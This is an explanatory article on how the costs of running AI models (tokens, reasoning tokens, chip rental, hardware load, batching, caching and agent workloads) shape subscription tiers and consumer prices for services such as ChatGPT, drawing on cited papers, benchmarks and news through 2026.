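# How inference costs shape subscription tiers and consumer prices for AI services

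## How AI services are run and sold

An AI service such as OpenAI's ChatGPT answers questions, writes text and computer code, and makes images through an app or web browser. Its model, a very large set of numbers fitted to text and other data, usually runs on specialised chips in a data centre rather than on the customer's device. Every answer occupies those chips for a while, and the chips, building and electricity all cost money. Yet most consumers pay a fixed monthly fee, or nothing, however many questions they ask. Providers use price tiers, usage limits, credits, advertising and bundles to bring what people pay closer to what their use costs.

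### One request, from a phone to a data centre and back

When someone sends a question from an app on their phone, most of the work happens in a data centre. Software there adds whatever else the model needs, such as the earlier part of the conversation, and feeds everything to a model that has already been trained. Running a trained model to answer a request is called *inference*.

The firm that sells an AI app may not own the data centre that runs it. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Who Pays for Thinking?*, analyse a three-party chain in which users buy answers from a model firm and the model firm buys computing from a cloud company. They point to OpenAI, which has committed to buying Azure cloud services from Microsoft and shares revenue with Microsoft up to a cap. Subscription fees may therefore have to cover the cloud company's charges before the model firm keeps anything.

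Models read and write text in *tokens*, units that are often part of a word, and developers pay by the token. According to OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens*, a token of English text is about four characters long, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. The word "red" can be a different token when it is capitalized or has a space before it, and different models may split the same sentence into different numbers of tokens. The model processes the input tokens and then generates output tokens, which software turns back into text and sends to the user's phone.

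Many recent models generate a lot of text before the visible answer begins. The tokens they produce while working towards an answer are called *reasoning tokens*. Users often never see them, but the chips still have to produce them, and OpenAI bills developers for them as output. One example in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for programmers, has 75 input tokens and 1,186 output tokens, of which 1,024, or about six-sevenths, are reasoning. The user sees the remaining 162, perhaps 120 words. Reasoning can take from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, depending on the difficulty of the problem. If a programmer sets a low limit on output, the model can reach it while still reasoning, and the programmer then pays for the reasoning but receives no answer.

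Programmers who build a model into their own products call it through an application programming interface, or API. The *API list price* is the published price per million tokens for this kind of use. Input and output have separate prices, and output costs more. *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) records the prices of two models OpenAI released in November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra, its model for the hardest work, cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol cost $2 and $10. If Astra used the same number of tokens as in the example above, the request would cost about 4.8 cents at list price, including 4.1 cents for the hidden reasoning. The same tokens would cost 1.2 cents on Sol.

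Those cents are the price a developer pays, not OpenAI's cost of producing the answer. In late September 2026 OpenAI listed GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, at a standard $10 per million input tokens, and at $5 and $20 under other classes of service. Faster service may well cost more to provide, but when one model sells at both half and double its standard rate, its list price is at best a rough guide to the provider's cost.

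### What another answer costs

*Marginal cost* is the cost of supplying one more unit, here one more answer or one more user. For ordinary software it is close to zero. A firm that sells a word processor can add a customer for the price of a little storage and network traffic, and its costs barely change whether that customer writes one letter a month or fifty. Software companies could therefore charge a flat fee per person without measuring use. Gupta (2026) argues in *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*, a survey of how 75 AI products and platforms charge, that AI ended this arrangement because every inference costs money and customers' use differs by orders of magnitude.

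Computing time is also scarce. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a paper on the prices of AI models, traces the marginal cost of a token to chips, electricity and memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data in and out of its memory. The cost per token falls when a chip handles many requests together and stays busy. But hardware limits how much work a provider can do at once, and the provider cannot store unused capacity from the night for the afternoon rush. At busy times, one person's long request can delay another's.

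Requests also vary in cost. Willison tests new models by asking each to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the drawing cost 11.55 cents at list price on the "high" effort setting and 88.71 cents on the maximum setting, nearly eight times as much, though a subscriber would have sent one message in either case.

Training, which produces the model, is a separate expense that the firm pays before customers ask anything. OpenAI (2022) built ChatGPT from a model that had finished training early that year, months before the public could use the chatbot. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* puts the cost of training one model between $1 million and $400 million. Economists call such spending *sunk* because it has already been spent and does not depend on how many questions the model answers. The firm must still recover the money, and AI firms keep training new models, so a firm can earn money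 on every answer and still lose money overall.

*Gross margin* is revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service, as a share of revenue. If a hypothetical subscriber pays $20 a month and their requests cost the provider $8 to answer, the provider keeps $12, a gross margin of 60%. If the subscriber starts asking twice as much, the cost rises to $16 and the margin drops to 20%. At three times the original use, the cost is $24, and the provider loses $4 a month even though the subscriber has broken no rules. These figures exclude the cost of training.

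*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), a paper that favours smaller models, argues that one complex question could use several dollars' worth of reasoning tokens, which would make flat-rate subscriptions unsustainable. That figure looks high. It is based on the $25 per million output tokens charged for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. At that price, $3 buys 120,000 tokens, more than the "tens of thousands" that OpenAI gives as the upper range. The $25 is also the price charged to customers rather than the provider's cost. Even so, under a flat fee, harder questions reduce the provider's margin because they raise costs without adding revenue.

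### The ways of charging

A *free tier* lets people use a service without paying, usually with smaller allowances or weaker models. Of the 44 products for which Gupta could establish an entry price in September 2026, 25 let people start for free, through a free tier, a trial or starter credits.

A *flat-rate plan* is a subscription that charges the same fee however much the customer uses it, up to the plan's limits. It is the most common arrangement among companies built around AI that publish their prices. Of the 29 such products in Gupta's sample, 16 offered a subscription with a usage quota. Another 23 products published no prices, so the true share could be quite different.

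Under *metered pricing*, customers pay in proportion to use, as with electricity. Developers who call a model through an API pay this way. Some pay afterward, while others, including the API customers of OpenAI and Anthropic, pay from a prepaid balance.

*Credits* are prepaid units that different AI actions use at different rates. A short video, for example, might use many more credits than a picture. Many apps that make images, music, speech or video include a monthly quota of credits in a flat-rate plan, which combines a subscription with metered pricing.

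*Advertising* brings in money from companies that want the user's attention. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would begin testing advertisements in the United States on ChatGPT's free tier and its cheapest paid plan. Advertising does not lower the cost of producing an answer. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models the choice between advertising and subscriptions mathematically. It assigns a free answer the same inference cost with or without an advertisement, and a subscriber's answer a cost at least as high.

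*Bundling* means including AI features in a subscription or device sold mainly for something else. Microsoft, for example, includes its Copilot assistant in some business subscriptions to its office software. Gupta found these subscriptions priced at $18 to $32 per user per month in September 2026.

Whether a provider charges a metered or fixed price affects both the customer's bill and how much computing the provider has reason to spend on an answer. Feng and Stiller write the metered bill as *b* + *pH*, where *b* is a base charge, *H* is the number of hidden tokens and *p* is the price of each. The fixed bill is *P*. If the model uses another thousand hidden tokens, the metered bill rises by 1,000*p* and the fixed bill does not change. Under a fixed price, a model firm that rents its chips by the hour therefore has a reason to keep the thinking short. A firm that pays the cloud a flat fee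 for capacity does not have this reason, because the extra thinking costs it nothing.

Feng and Stiller also measured the incentive to do more computing under metered pricing. They ran 106 programming problems on five model set-ups and compared bills with costs for the three that had published prices. As they allowed more attempts at each problem, the metered bill grew faster than the computing cost in every configuration they measured, so longer work was more profitable for the provider. Neither pricing rule necessarily benefits customers, since metered pricing can encourage computing that is worth less than it costs, and a fixed price can discourage computing that would have been worth paying for. The fixed price in their model covers a single request. A monthly subscription further weakens the link between price and computing, because the fee doesn't depend on the number or length of requests.

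### ChatGPT's first paid plans

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a free research preview. Sam Altman, its chief executive, later recalled that the company had no business model for it. *Sam Altman says he’s losing money on OpenAI’s $200-per-month subscriptions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports his account of a meeting that December, where he asked for any idea for paying the bills because "we can't go on". The company tried out two prices, $20 and $42. People found $42 a little too much, and OpenAI settled on $20 without a formal pricing study. Nothing in Altman's account suggests that OpenAI based the price on the cost of serving a subscriber.

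The $20 plan, ChatGPT Plus, followed in February 2023. At first it mostly offered access at peak times, faster responses and early use of new features, which are worth paying for only when computing time is short. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Plus* (2023) says the fee would also help keep the service free for everyone else, so from the start a subscriber's $20 had to cover some of the cost of serving people who paid nothing.

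On 5 December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was offering a new plan, ChatGPT Pro, at $200 a month, ten times the price of Plus. OpenAI tied the plan to the "significantly more compute" needed by models that take extra time to reason through hard questions. Subscribers got unlimited access to o1, then the company's most capable model, and a mode that used more computing to think harder. They still paid a flat fee, and one month later Altman wrote that OpenAI was losing money on the plan because people used it much more than expected.

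OpenAI has since added cheaper and more expensive plans. ChatGPT Go costs $8 a month in the United States, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go, now available worldwide* (2026), and the top version of Pro cost $500 a month in late 2026, according to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*. Plus still cost $20 a month in January 2026, although by then it included reasoning models and a coding agent, neither of which existed in ChatGPT when OpenAI set the price. Subscribers could therefore ask for far more work for the same fixed fee, which has to cover costs that vary with use.

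## What one request costs to answer

Chip time makes up most of the cost of an answer. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) prices a server with eight of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips at $350,000. Over two years of continuous use, that comes to $20 an hour, and electricity adds $1. The cost of a request therefore depends mainly on how long it occupies the chips and how many other requests share them.

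### From an hour of chip time to a million tokens

Dividing the hourly cost of a chip by the tokens it produces in that hour gives the cost of the tokens:

cost per million tokens = hourly chip cost × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second × hardware load)

The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Tokens per second is the most the chip can produce when it is full, and *hardware load* is the share of that capacity in use, averaged over every hour the provider pays for. For example, if a chip costs $3 an hour and can produce 1,000 tokens a second, it produces 3.6 million tokens an hour at full load, at a cost of about 83 cents per million. At 50% load, it produces half as many tokens for the same $3, so the cost rises to about $1.67 per million. At that rate, a 500-token answer (about 375 words) costs about 0.08 cents in chip time.

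The hourly cost depends on who is paying. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, a benchmark page from a firm that studies the chip industry, puts the cost at $1.17 for a very large cloud company that owned its H100s in July 2026. Renters paid more. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions stood at $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Customers without a long-term contract paid $6.98 on Microsoft's Azure cloud, the price Patil's *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) uses for a series of cost measurements. Reserving chips in advance or accepting interruptions lowers the price to between 30% and 70% of the full rate. In the example above, with the load still at 50%, an hourly cost of $1.17 works out to 65 cents per million tokens, and $6.98 works out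 to $3.88.

Hardware load can matter even more. Patil ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on one H100 chip and sent it requests at rates from 1 to 200 a second. Each request had 512 input tokens and requested 256 output tokens. The cost per output token is the cost of all the chip's work, including reading the input, divided by the number of output tokens.

| Requests per second | Hardware load | Median wait for the first token | Chip cost per million output tokens |
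|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 0.04 seconds | $7.60 |
| 5 | 20% | 0.04 seconds | $1.54 |
| 10 | 39% | 0.05 seconds | $0.79 |
| 25 | 85% | 0.11 seconds | $0.37 |
| 50 | 98% | 0.42 seconds | $0.32 |
| 200 | 100% | 3.75 seconds | $0.31 |

At one request a second, the chip produced about 255 tokens a second out of a possible 6,238, and each token cost 24 times as much as at full load. But a provider can't simply run its chips at full load. At 200 requests a second, one user in a hundred waited more than seven seconds for the first word. Patil then required that 99% of requests get their first word within 0.3 seconds, and also limited the gaps between tokens. The cheapest request rate that met both limits was 25 a second, at 37 cents per million tokens. The model is much smaller than those behind the leading chat apps, so these dollar amounts are a poor guide to ChatGPT's costs. Low use should still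 raise the cost per token for larger models, because the rent on a chip is the same however much it is used.

Consumer services can't avoid some idle time, since people ask fewer questions at night. Suppose a provider's chips run at 80% load for the eight busiest hours of the day and at 20% for the other sixteen, an average of 40%. With the $3 chip, a provider that looked only at its busy hours would estimate a cost of $1.04 per million tokens, half the true $2.08. Providers can reduce idle time by selling the quiet hours to customers who can wait. Patil notes that developers who accept delayed answers typically pay about half the API list price.

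### Why writing costs more than reading

A model reads its input all at once but writes its output one token at a time, because each new token depends on those before it. At each writing step, the chip must fetch the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the model, from memory again, and it does very little arithmetic with each one. Yuan and Long describe reading as limited by how fast the chip can calculate, and writing by how fast it can move data. A chip built for fast arithmetic is idle for most of the writing stage while data arrives from memory. API list prices have the same pattern, with output typically costing about five times as much as input.

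*Batching*, or handling many requests together, lets the chip fetch a weight once and use it for the next token of every request in the batch. For a model that uses all its weights for every token, Yuan and Long calculate that an H100 needs about 148 simultaneous users before arithmetic, rather than memory, becomes the limit. Many large models are *mixtures of experts*, which send each token to only a few of their many parts. Two users' tokens may then need different weights, so fewer requests share each fetched weight. For DeepSeek-R1, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the required number rises to about 4,700 users.

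Yuan and Long calculate how this affects the cost of running that model. An eight-chip server can serve 16 users at 17 tokens a second each, for about $21 per million output tokens. Putting 100 users on the same server cuts the cost to $9.41, but each then receives only six tokens a second, which is slower than people read. A cluster of 96 chips with thousands of users lowers the cost to 26 cents. The paper promotes another company's chip for small installations, so Yuan and Long had a reason to choose cases in which one server of Nvidia chips does badly. The SemiAnalysis benchmark shows a smaller effect in the same direction: on H100s, the cost of running DeepSeek-R1 rose from 59 cents to $2.18 per million tokens as the number of simultaneous requests fell from about 95 to 16. A popular service can therefore have much lower costs per token than a small competitor running the same model on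 the same chips.

Larger batches also make each user wait longer. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debrief 128 Days Later* describes how providers adjust batch size to choose between cheaper tokens and faster ones. Speed becomes expensive near the limit of the hardware. *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* puts the cost on GB300s, a newer Nvidia system, at 5 cents per million tokens when each user receives 95 tokens a second, 14 cents at 167 tokens a second, and 67 cents at 240. Answers two and a half times as fast thus cost about 13 times as much. Costs at these speeds also depend on the chip. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, a later and larger model, SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* gives costs from $1.41 to $5.92 at 200 tokens a second per user, and one of the chips compared could not reach that speed. A higher price for a "fast" mode may therefore reflect higher costs.

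### Caching and long conversations

Each new message is sent to the model with the earlier conversation, so the input grows even if the questions stay short. Suppose each question has 100 tokens and each answer has 400. The first request has 100 input tokens, and the twentieth has 9,600 because it includes the previous 19 questions and answers. At GPT-6.2 Sol's list prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the first exchange costs 0.42 cents and the twentieth costs 2.32 cents.

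Providers reduce this expense by *caching*. As a model reads, it computes intermediate results for each token and keeps them in the chip's memory while it writes. If the provider stores those results after the answer, the model doesn't have to reread the same text at the next message. Patil reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge developers roughly a tenth as much for cached input. If all the repeated text in the twentieth exchange qualified for that discount, its price would fall to about 0.61 cents. Providers can also cache the instructions that an app places before every user's message. Caching saves little when a chip is nearly empty, though, because the provider pays the same rent even if the chip skips some reading.

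The stored results also take up memory until the answer is finished. A long conversation needs more of it, which leaves room for fewer requests in the batch. Microsoft researchers St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in a working service in *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*. They studied one peak hour of traffic from one region, where separate groups of chips served short, medium and long inputs. The chips for short inputs handled batches 14 times as large as those for long ones. Short requests made up over 70% of the traffic and used less than 20% of the chips, while long requests made up under 9% of the traffic and used more than 60%. On average, a long request cost about 26 times as much as a short one.

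Longer answers account for part of that difference, but not most of it. Each machine in the short group handled 24 times as many requests as one in the long group and produced 12 times as many tokens, so a long request led to about twice as much output as a short one. Each output token in the long group also took around 12 times as much machine time, including the time for reading the input. Counting only messages or only output tokens would miss nearly all of this difference.

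Separating the requests by length roughly halved the number of chips the service needed. In a mixed system, a short question may wait behind a long document, so the operator has to add chips to keep waiting times down, even though most of the new capacity then stands idle. The researchers calculated that adding 10% more requests to a full system would raise the cost of the chips by 2.75% if all the new requests were short and by 71.5% if all were long. The study gives only relative costs, not dollar amounts, and one hour of one region's traffic may not resemble the traffic of a consumer chat app. But a provider that budgets for an "average" request could badly underestimate its costs if more of its customers start uploading long documents.

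### Smaller models

A model with fewer weights needs less memory and less arithmetic for each token. Alazraki, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions*, compared four sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Based on published API prices and four input tokens for every output token, the smallest cost 5 cents per million tokens and the largest 36 cents. They tested the models on 753 research and coding tasks, running them as *agents*, programs that work through a task in several steps and can use tools such as web search.

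The smallest model succeeded about 90% as often as the largest on tasks that took human experts six seconds or less, but only about 21% as often on tasks that took them between 12.5 minutes and an hour. Except on easy tasks, the large model didn't offset its higher price by working more briefly. Using the large model for everything wastes money on simple questions, but the small model often fails on hard ones. A subscriber who gets a bad answer may also ask again, which costs the provider more money.

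Sending each task to a suitable model can avoid some of this waste. In the system that Alazraki and colleagues built, each model writes a short plan, and a scoring process picks one by weighing its likely quality against its likely cost. Only the chosen model carries out its plan. This cut spending by 35% compared with using the largest model for every task, and solved slightly more tasks. The saving was 42% for research and 25% for coding.

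A model's total size is not always a good guide to its cost. Patil also tested a mixture-of-experts model that has 30 billion weights but uses only 3 billion for each token. With its weights stored in 8 bits each instead of the usual 16, it cost 21 cents per million output tokens at full load. The 8-billion-weight Llama model, stored the same way, cost 24 cents. The 8-bit storage raised the number of tokens per second by 31% for Llama and by 74% for the larger model. This comparison covers only one pair of models, and the gap is narrow, but it shows why outsiders can't infer a model's cost from its advertised size.

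### From a chat reply to an hour of agent work

At Sol's list prices, a chat request with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output is priced at 0.9 cents, with 0.4 cents for the input and 0.5 for the output. If OpenAI sells the model at a profit, the request probably costs OpenAI less than that. The same question with 20,000 tokens of output, most of them reasoning, is priced at 20.4 cents. That would be a long response, but it is within the range OpenAI gives for reasoning.

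Images and video need a different calculation because many of the models that make them refine the whole picture over repeated passes instead of writing one token after another. The simplest way to estimate the cost is to multiply the number of chips by the time they are busy and the hourly rate per chip. At $3 an hour, an image that takes one chip ten seconds costs about 0.8 cents. A video clip needs far more work because its many frames have to fit together. If it takes eight of the same chips two minutes, it costs 80 cents. Both durations are illustrative, and a different model or resolution could change them several times over.

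An agent can call a model hundreds of times during one task. Alazraki and colleagues put the length of agents' work at tens of thousands to millions of tokens. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls in an hour, each with 50,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, and 95% of the input repeats text from earlier calls. At Sol's list prices, the hour costs $1.95 with a 90% discount for cached input and $10.50 without it.

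| Request | Assumed work | Amount | What the amount measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat reply | 2,000 tokens in, 500 out | 0.9 cents | API list price |
| Long reasoning answer | 2,000 tokens in, 20,000 out | 20.4 cents | API list price |
| Image | 1 chip for 10 seconds | 0.8 cents | Illustrative chip cost |
| Video clip | 8 chips for 2 minutes | 80 cents | Illustrative chip cost |
| Hour of agent work | 5 million tokens in, mostly cached; 50,000 out | $1.95 | API list price |

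The chip cost of the agent's hour could be much lower than its list price. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* includes a test with the long, repetitive inputs typical of agents. On GB300 systems, the cost per million tokens, counting input and output together, ranges from about 0.9 cents with some 530 requests running at once to 17.9 cents with only one. At those rates, the 5.05 million tokens in the example would cost a very large owner of chips between 5 and 90 cents. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a different model from Sol, so the gap between these costs and Sol's list price is not OpenAI's profit margin.

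Even with these rough inputs, the hour of agent work costs more than 200 times as much as the chat reply at the same list prices. An agent can also keep working overnight, whereas a person runs out of things to ask after a few dozen chat messages a day.

### The 2023 estimate of a ChatGPT query

*The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023), published by SemiAnalysis in February 2023, was an early attempt to calculate the cost of a ChatGPT answer. It estimated that the service used 28,936 chips at $1 per chip-hour, for a total of $694,444 a day. It assumed 13 million daily users who each received 15 answers, or 195 million answers a day, which works out to 0.36 cents ($0.0036) per answer.

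The estimate of 0.36 cents per answer assumed that answers were 2,000 tokens long and that the chips were idle half the time. It works out at about $1.80 per million output tokens. Patel and Ahmad also calculated what it would cost Google to answer every search this way. They estimated that Google earned 1.61 cents from an average search and spent 1.06 cents on it, which left about half a cent. An extra 0.36 cents per search would have used up most of that and added about $36 billion a year to Google's costs.

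Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, later challenged the assumptions behind the estimate of 0.36 cents per answer. Its *How much energy does ChatGPT use* objects most strongly to the assumed answer length of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, which is far longer than a typical reply. If answers had averaged 500 tokens, and the cost had fallen in proportion, each would have cost 0.09 cents. Epoch AI also points out that the estimate used an older and less efficient chip, the A100, and assumed a model with 175 billion weights, while its own calculation for the later GPT-4o assumes 100 billion in use for each token. Epoch AI was studying electricity rather than money, so it offers no replacement for the 0.36 cents.

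The 2023 estimate falls somewhere in the middle of the wide range of later costs for open models. At the 26 cents per million tokens that Yuan and Long calculate for a large cluster, a 2,000-token answer from DeepSeek-R1 would cost 0.05 cents, about a seventh of that estimate. At the $21 per million they calculate for a single server, it would cost more than four cents. An answer length that was unrealistic for a chat reply in 2023 is now modest for a model that reasons before it replies.

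### Why the true cost remains uncertain

Anyone can rent chips and measure what an open model costs to run. For a closed model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, outsiders don't know the number of weights, the batch sizes, the hardware load or what the provider pays for its chips, and each of these can change the cost estimate severalfold. Outsiders can't work out the cost from list prices either, because a provider may sell at a large profit, or at a loss to win customers. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices even fell during 2026 while chip rents rose.

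A chip's hourly cost is by itself a poor guide to the cost of an answer. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of Nvidia's newer GB200 at $1.86 an hour for a large owner, compared with $1.17 for the H100. Yet at the slowest speed SemiAnalysis compared, the GB200 produced DeepSeek-R1's tokens for 8 cents per million, against 59 cents on the H100. OpenAI now has its own chip, Jalapeño, which SemiAnalysis estimates costs $1.47 an hour, but calculating its cost per answer also requires knowing how fast it runs OpenAI's models.

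"Cost per million tokens" can mean different things. Patil divides by output tokens alone, while some of SemiAnalysis' charts divide by input and output tokens together. For a request with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, the second method gives one-ninth the figure for the same expense. A lower cost per token also doesn't always mean a cheaper request. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) makes this point about electricity. Some of the energy goes to just keeping the chip running, and a longer answer spreads it over more tokens, so the energy per token falls while the total for the request rises.

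Even with all these numbers, a provider must choose between measuring the average cost of an answer and the cost of one more. If it has reserved 1,000 chips at $3 an hour, it owes $72,000 a day however many questions it answers. Dividing that by the number of answers gives the average cost. An extra question at three in the morning adds hardly anything to the bill, because the provider has to pay for the chips anyway. It may add some electricity, but electricity is only about 5% of the hourly cost of Yuan and Long's server.

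The same question can cost more than average to answer at the evening peak. If the chips are full, the provider has to make everyone wait longer, turn someone away or pay for more chips. In the Microsoft researchers' example of a full system, each additional long request added about seven times the average cost of a request, and each additional short one added about a quarter of the average.

Spare capacity may also have rental value. Some AI developers are renting out surplus servers they had committed to, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*. If a firm can find a tenant for an idle H100 at October's rate of $2.74 an hour, using the chip for its own subscribers means giving up that rent, even at night. Otherwise, nighttime questions are almost free to answer.

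## Why cheaper tokens have not simply meant cheaper plans

ChatGPT Plus kept its $20 price from 2023 to January 2026, while tokens became much cheaper. The price of a token is only part of what a subscriber costs:

cost per user = requests × tokens per request × cost per token

Cheaper tokens reduce a provider's bill only if customers don't use correspondingly more of them.

### More tokens can cancel the saving

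Suppose a provider's average cost falls from $10 to $1 per million tokens. Input, output and cached tokens have different costs, but this example uses a single average for simplicity. The table shows the monthly cost of one subscriber before and after the fall, for three patterns of use.

| Monthly use | Tokens | Cost at $10 per million | Cost at $1 per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 short answers of 500 tokens | 150,000 | $1.50 | $0.15 |
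| 270 short answers and 30 reasoning answers of 20,000 tokens | 735,000 | $7.35 | $0.74 |
| The same 300 answers and 10 agent tasks of 500,000 tokens | 5,735,000 | $57.35 | $5.74 |

The provider saves 90% if the subscriber keeps asking short questions. But if the same person starts using reasoning and gives an agent ten tasks a month, the provider pays $5.74, nearly four times what the short answers cost before tokens became cheaper. Reasoning alone could cancel the saving if just 23% of the 300 requests ran to 20,000 tokens, because the average answer would then be about ten times as long as before.

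Cheaper tokens also encourage this growth. At $10 per million tokens, a 20,000-token answer costs 20 cents, and a provider with a $20 plan would have to ration such answers strictly. At $1 per million, the same answer costs two cents, so the provider can offer such answers to everyone.

### How fast prices have fallen for the same capability

Comparing prices fairly over time requires a product that stays the same, but AI models keep changing. To account for this, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 API list prices with a capability score for each model, estimated from its results on public tests.

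The simplest price index follows each model's own list price for as long as the model is on sale. By that measure, prices fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Firms seldom cut the price of an existing model. They bring out a better one at a similar price, and an index that tracks each model separately misses the improvement. Zhu's main index therefore uses a regression:

log(price) = constant + *β* × capability + month effect

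Here *β* is the extra price that goes with extra capability, and the month effect is the change over time in the price of a fixed level of capability. On this measure, prices fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. If a provider's cost per token fell that fast, its subscribers could use 67% more tokens each year without raising its cost per user.

Half of the fall came in two months, February and September 2025, largely because of new, cheap models such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-5 nano. The index rose slightly from January to July 2026, but the rise was too small to distinguish from no change.

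The 40% figure also depends on the capability scores. If a model's training data include the questions from a public test, its score will be too high. Zhu found signs consistent with this in six of the ten tests that link older models to newer ones. Removing those six barely changed the models' ranking but did change the gaps between their scores, which the index depends on. Across Zhu's methods, with and without the six tests, the annual fall ranges from 29% to 59%. The index covers only list prices for text and code, so it leaves out developers' discounts and consumer subscriptions.

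Other researchers report much faster price falls. Zhu cites one estimate that the price of a given test result drops by a factor of five to ten each year, and another that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has dropped about thirteenfold a year since 2023. These studies track the cheapest way to reach a fixed standard, whereas Zhu's index averages over everything on sale. This difference in method can't fully explain the gap, because even the cheapest of the more capable models in Zhu's data became only 37% cheaper each year. The studies also cover different periods, and prices may well have fallen faster before 2025.

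There is a technical basis for some of the decline. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale and related each model's capability to the computing that went into training it:

capability = *k* × log(training compute) + quality of methods

They estimated *k* from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with several sizes built using the same methods. They then calculated how fast the last term had risen among the best models. Their central estimate is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but their estimates range from no fall to a fiftyfold one.

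This is a saving on training, so it doesn't enter the formula for cost per user, though better methods may still make answers cheaper if they lead to smaller models. Judging by Ho and colleagues' figures, firms used the better methods to build stronger models, when they could have trained equally good ones for far less. With training compute held constant, better methods would have raised capability by about 0.3 units a year on the paper's scale. The best models actually improved by 0.55 units a year, so firms must also have been increasing their training compute.

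### Paying the same for the newest model

Suppose last year's best model cost $10 per million tokens. This year a small model does equally well for $4, and the new best model costs $10. The price of last year's quality has fallen by 60%, but a customer who always wants the best still pays $10. Zhu's data are similar. The average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year, so the entire 40% decline comes from the models getting better.

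A customer who keeps up with new releases can even pay more. In late November 2026, Google Cloud listed Gemini 3 Flash Preview, an early model in Google's lower-priced Flash line, at $0.50 per million input tokens. The later Gemini 3.5 Flash cost $1.50. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same standard price, though Google was selling it at half price until the end of the year.

The premium for better models has shrunk. In Zhu's main analysis, models one standard deviation more capable cost about 2.2 times as much in the earliest 13 months and 1.6 times as much in the latest.

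A lower price per token doesn't always mean a lower price for the same text. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $25 per million output tokens, and the later Opus 5.5 costs $20, or 20% less, according to Sacra's company profile *Anthropic*. But Anthropic also changed how its models divide text into tokens. Claude 4.7 and later models use about 30% more tokens for the same text, according to the Anthropic pricing page quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. At that rate, a text that took a million tokens in Opus 4.6 takes 1.3 million in Opus 5.5 and costs $26, a dollar more. Opus 5.5 may still be the better buy if it needs fewer words or fewer attempts, but an index of prices per token doesn't measure either effect.

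When a provider moves flat-rate subscribers to a newer model at the same monthly fee, the subscribers get better answers and the provider absorbs any change in its costs.

### Growth in tokens per task and per customer

Figures for how many tokens the average subscriber uses are hard to find, so most evidence of growing use comes from businesses. In an interview for Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst named Rolfes said customers were deploying more agents, the agents were completing more steps, and each task was using more tokens. Rolfes gave no figure for the increase.

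Sacra reports that Anthropic's *net revenue retention*, which compares what the same customers paid a year apart, was about 900% in September 2026. Customers from a year earlier were therefore paying around nine times as much. List prices hadn't risen nearly that much, so these customers must have been using many more tokens or choosing more expensive models. The figure is a poor guide to the typical person with a $20 plan, though, because about 11,900 large customers brought in 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the year.

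Sacra describes an Anthropic biology search in September 2026 in which about 950 agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours, or around 220,000 tokens each. The whole search used as many tokens as 84,000 short chat exchanges of 2,500 tokens each, which is more than four years of chatting at 50 exchanges a day. Hardly any consumer will run 950 agents, but a subscriber who runs one for a day at the same rate uses as many tokens as 88 of those exchanges.

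Businesses on metered pricing notice the growth in their bills. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI*, from March 2026, cites data from Ramp, which tracks business expenses, showing that total corporate spending on AI rose as token prices fell. By June some customers were objecting to the cost. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) includes one consultant's anecdote about an extreme case, in which a client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month, a bill that a flat-rate subscriber could never receive.

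The ideal measure would be the price per completed task, which combines the price of a token with the number of tokens a task needs. Zhu tried to calculate this and could not establish whether it had risen or fallen. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to all the earlier months, so the calculation could not show any change in a model's own token use over time.

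### Price cuts and increases in 2026

Consumer plans did become cheaper in 2026, most visibly in June, when Google cut its entry-level AI Plus plan from $7.99 to $4.99 a month, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026). Google had lowered its top plan from $250 to $200 the month before. OpenAI was considering significant cuts because it expected Anthropic to cut prices. PYMNTS links the competition to slower subscriber growth and more careful spending by businesses.

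Meta, by contrast, had relied on free services and advertising, and in May it began testing paid AI subscriptions at $7.99 to $19.99 a month. These gave the other companies a new competitor near the bottom of the market.

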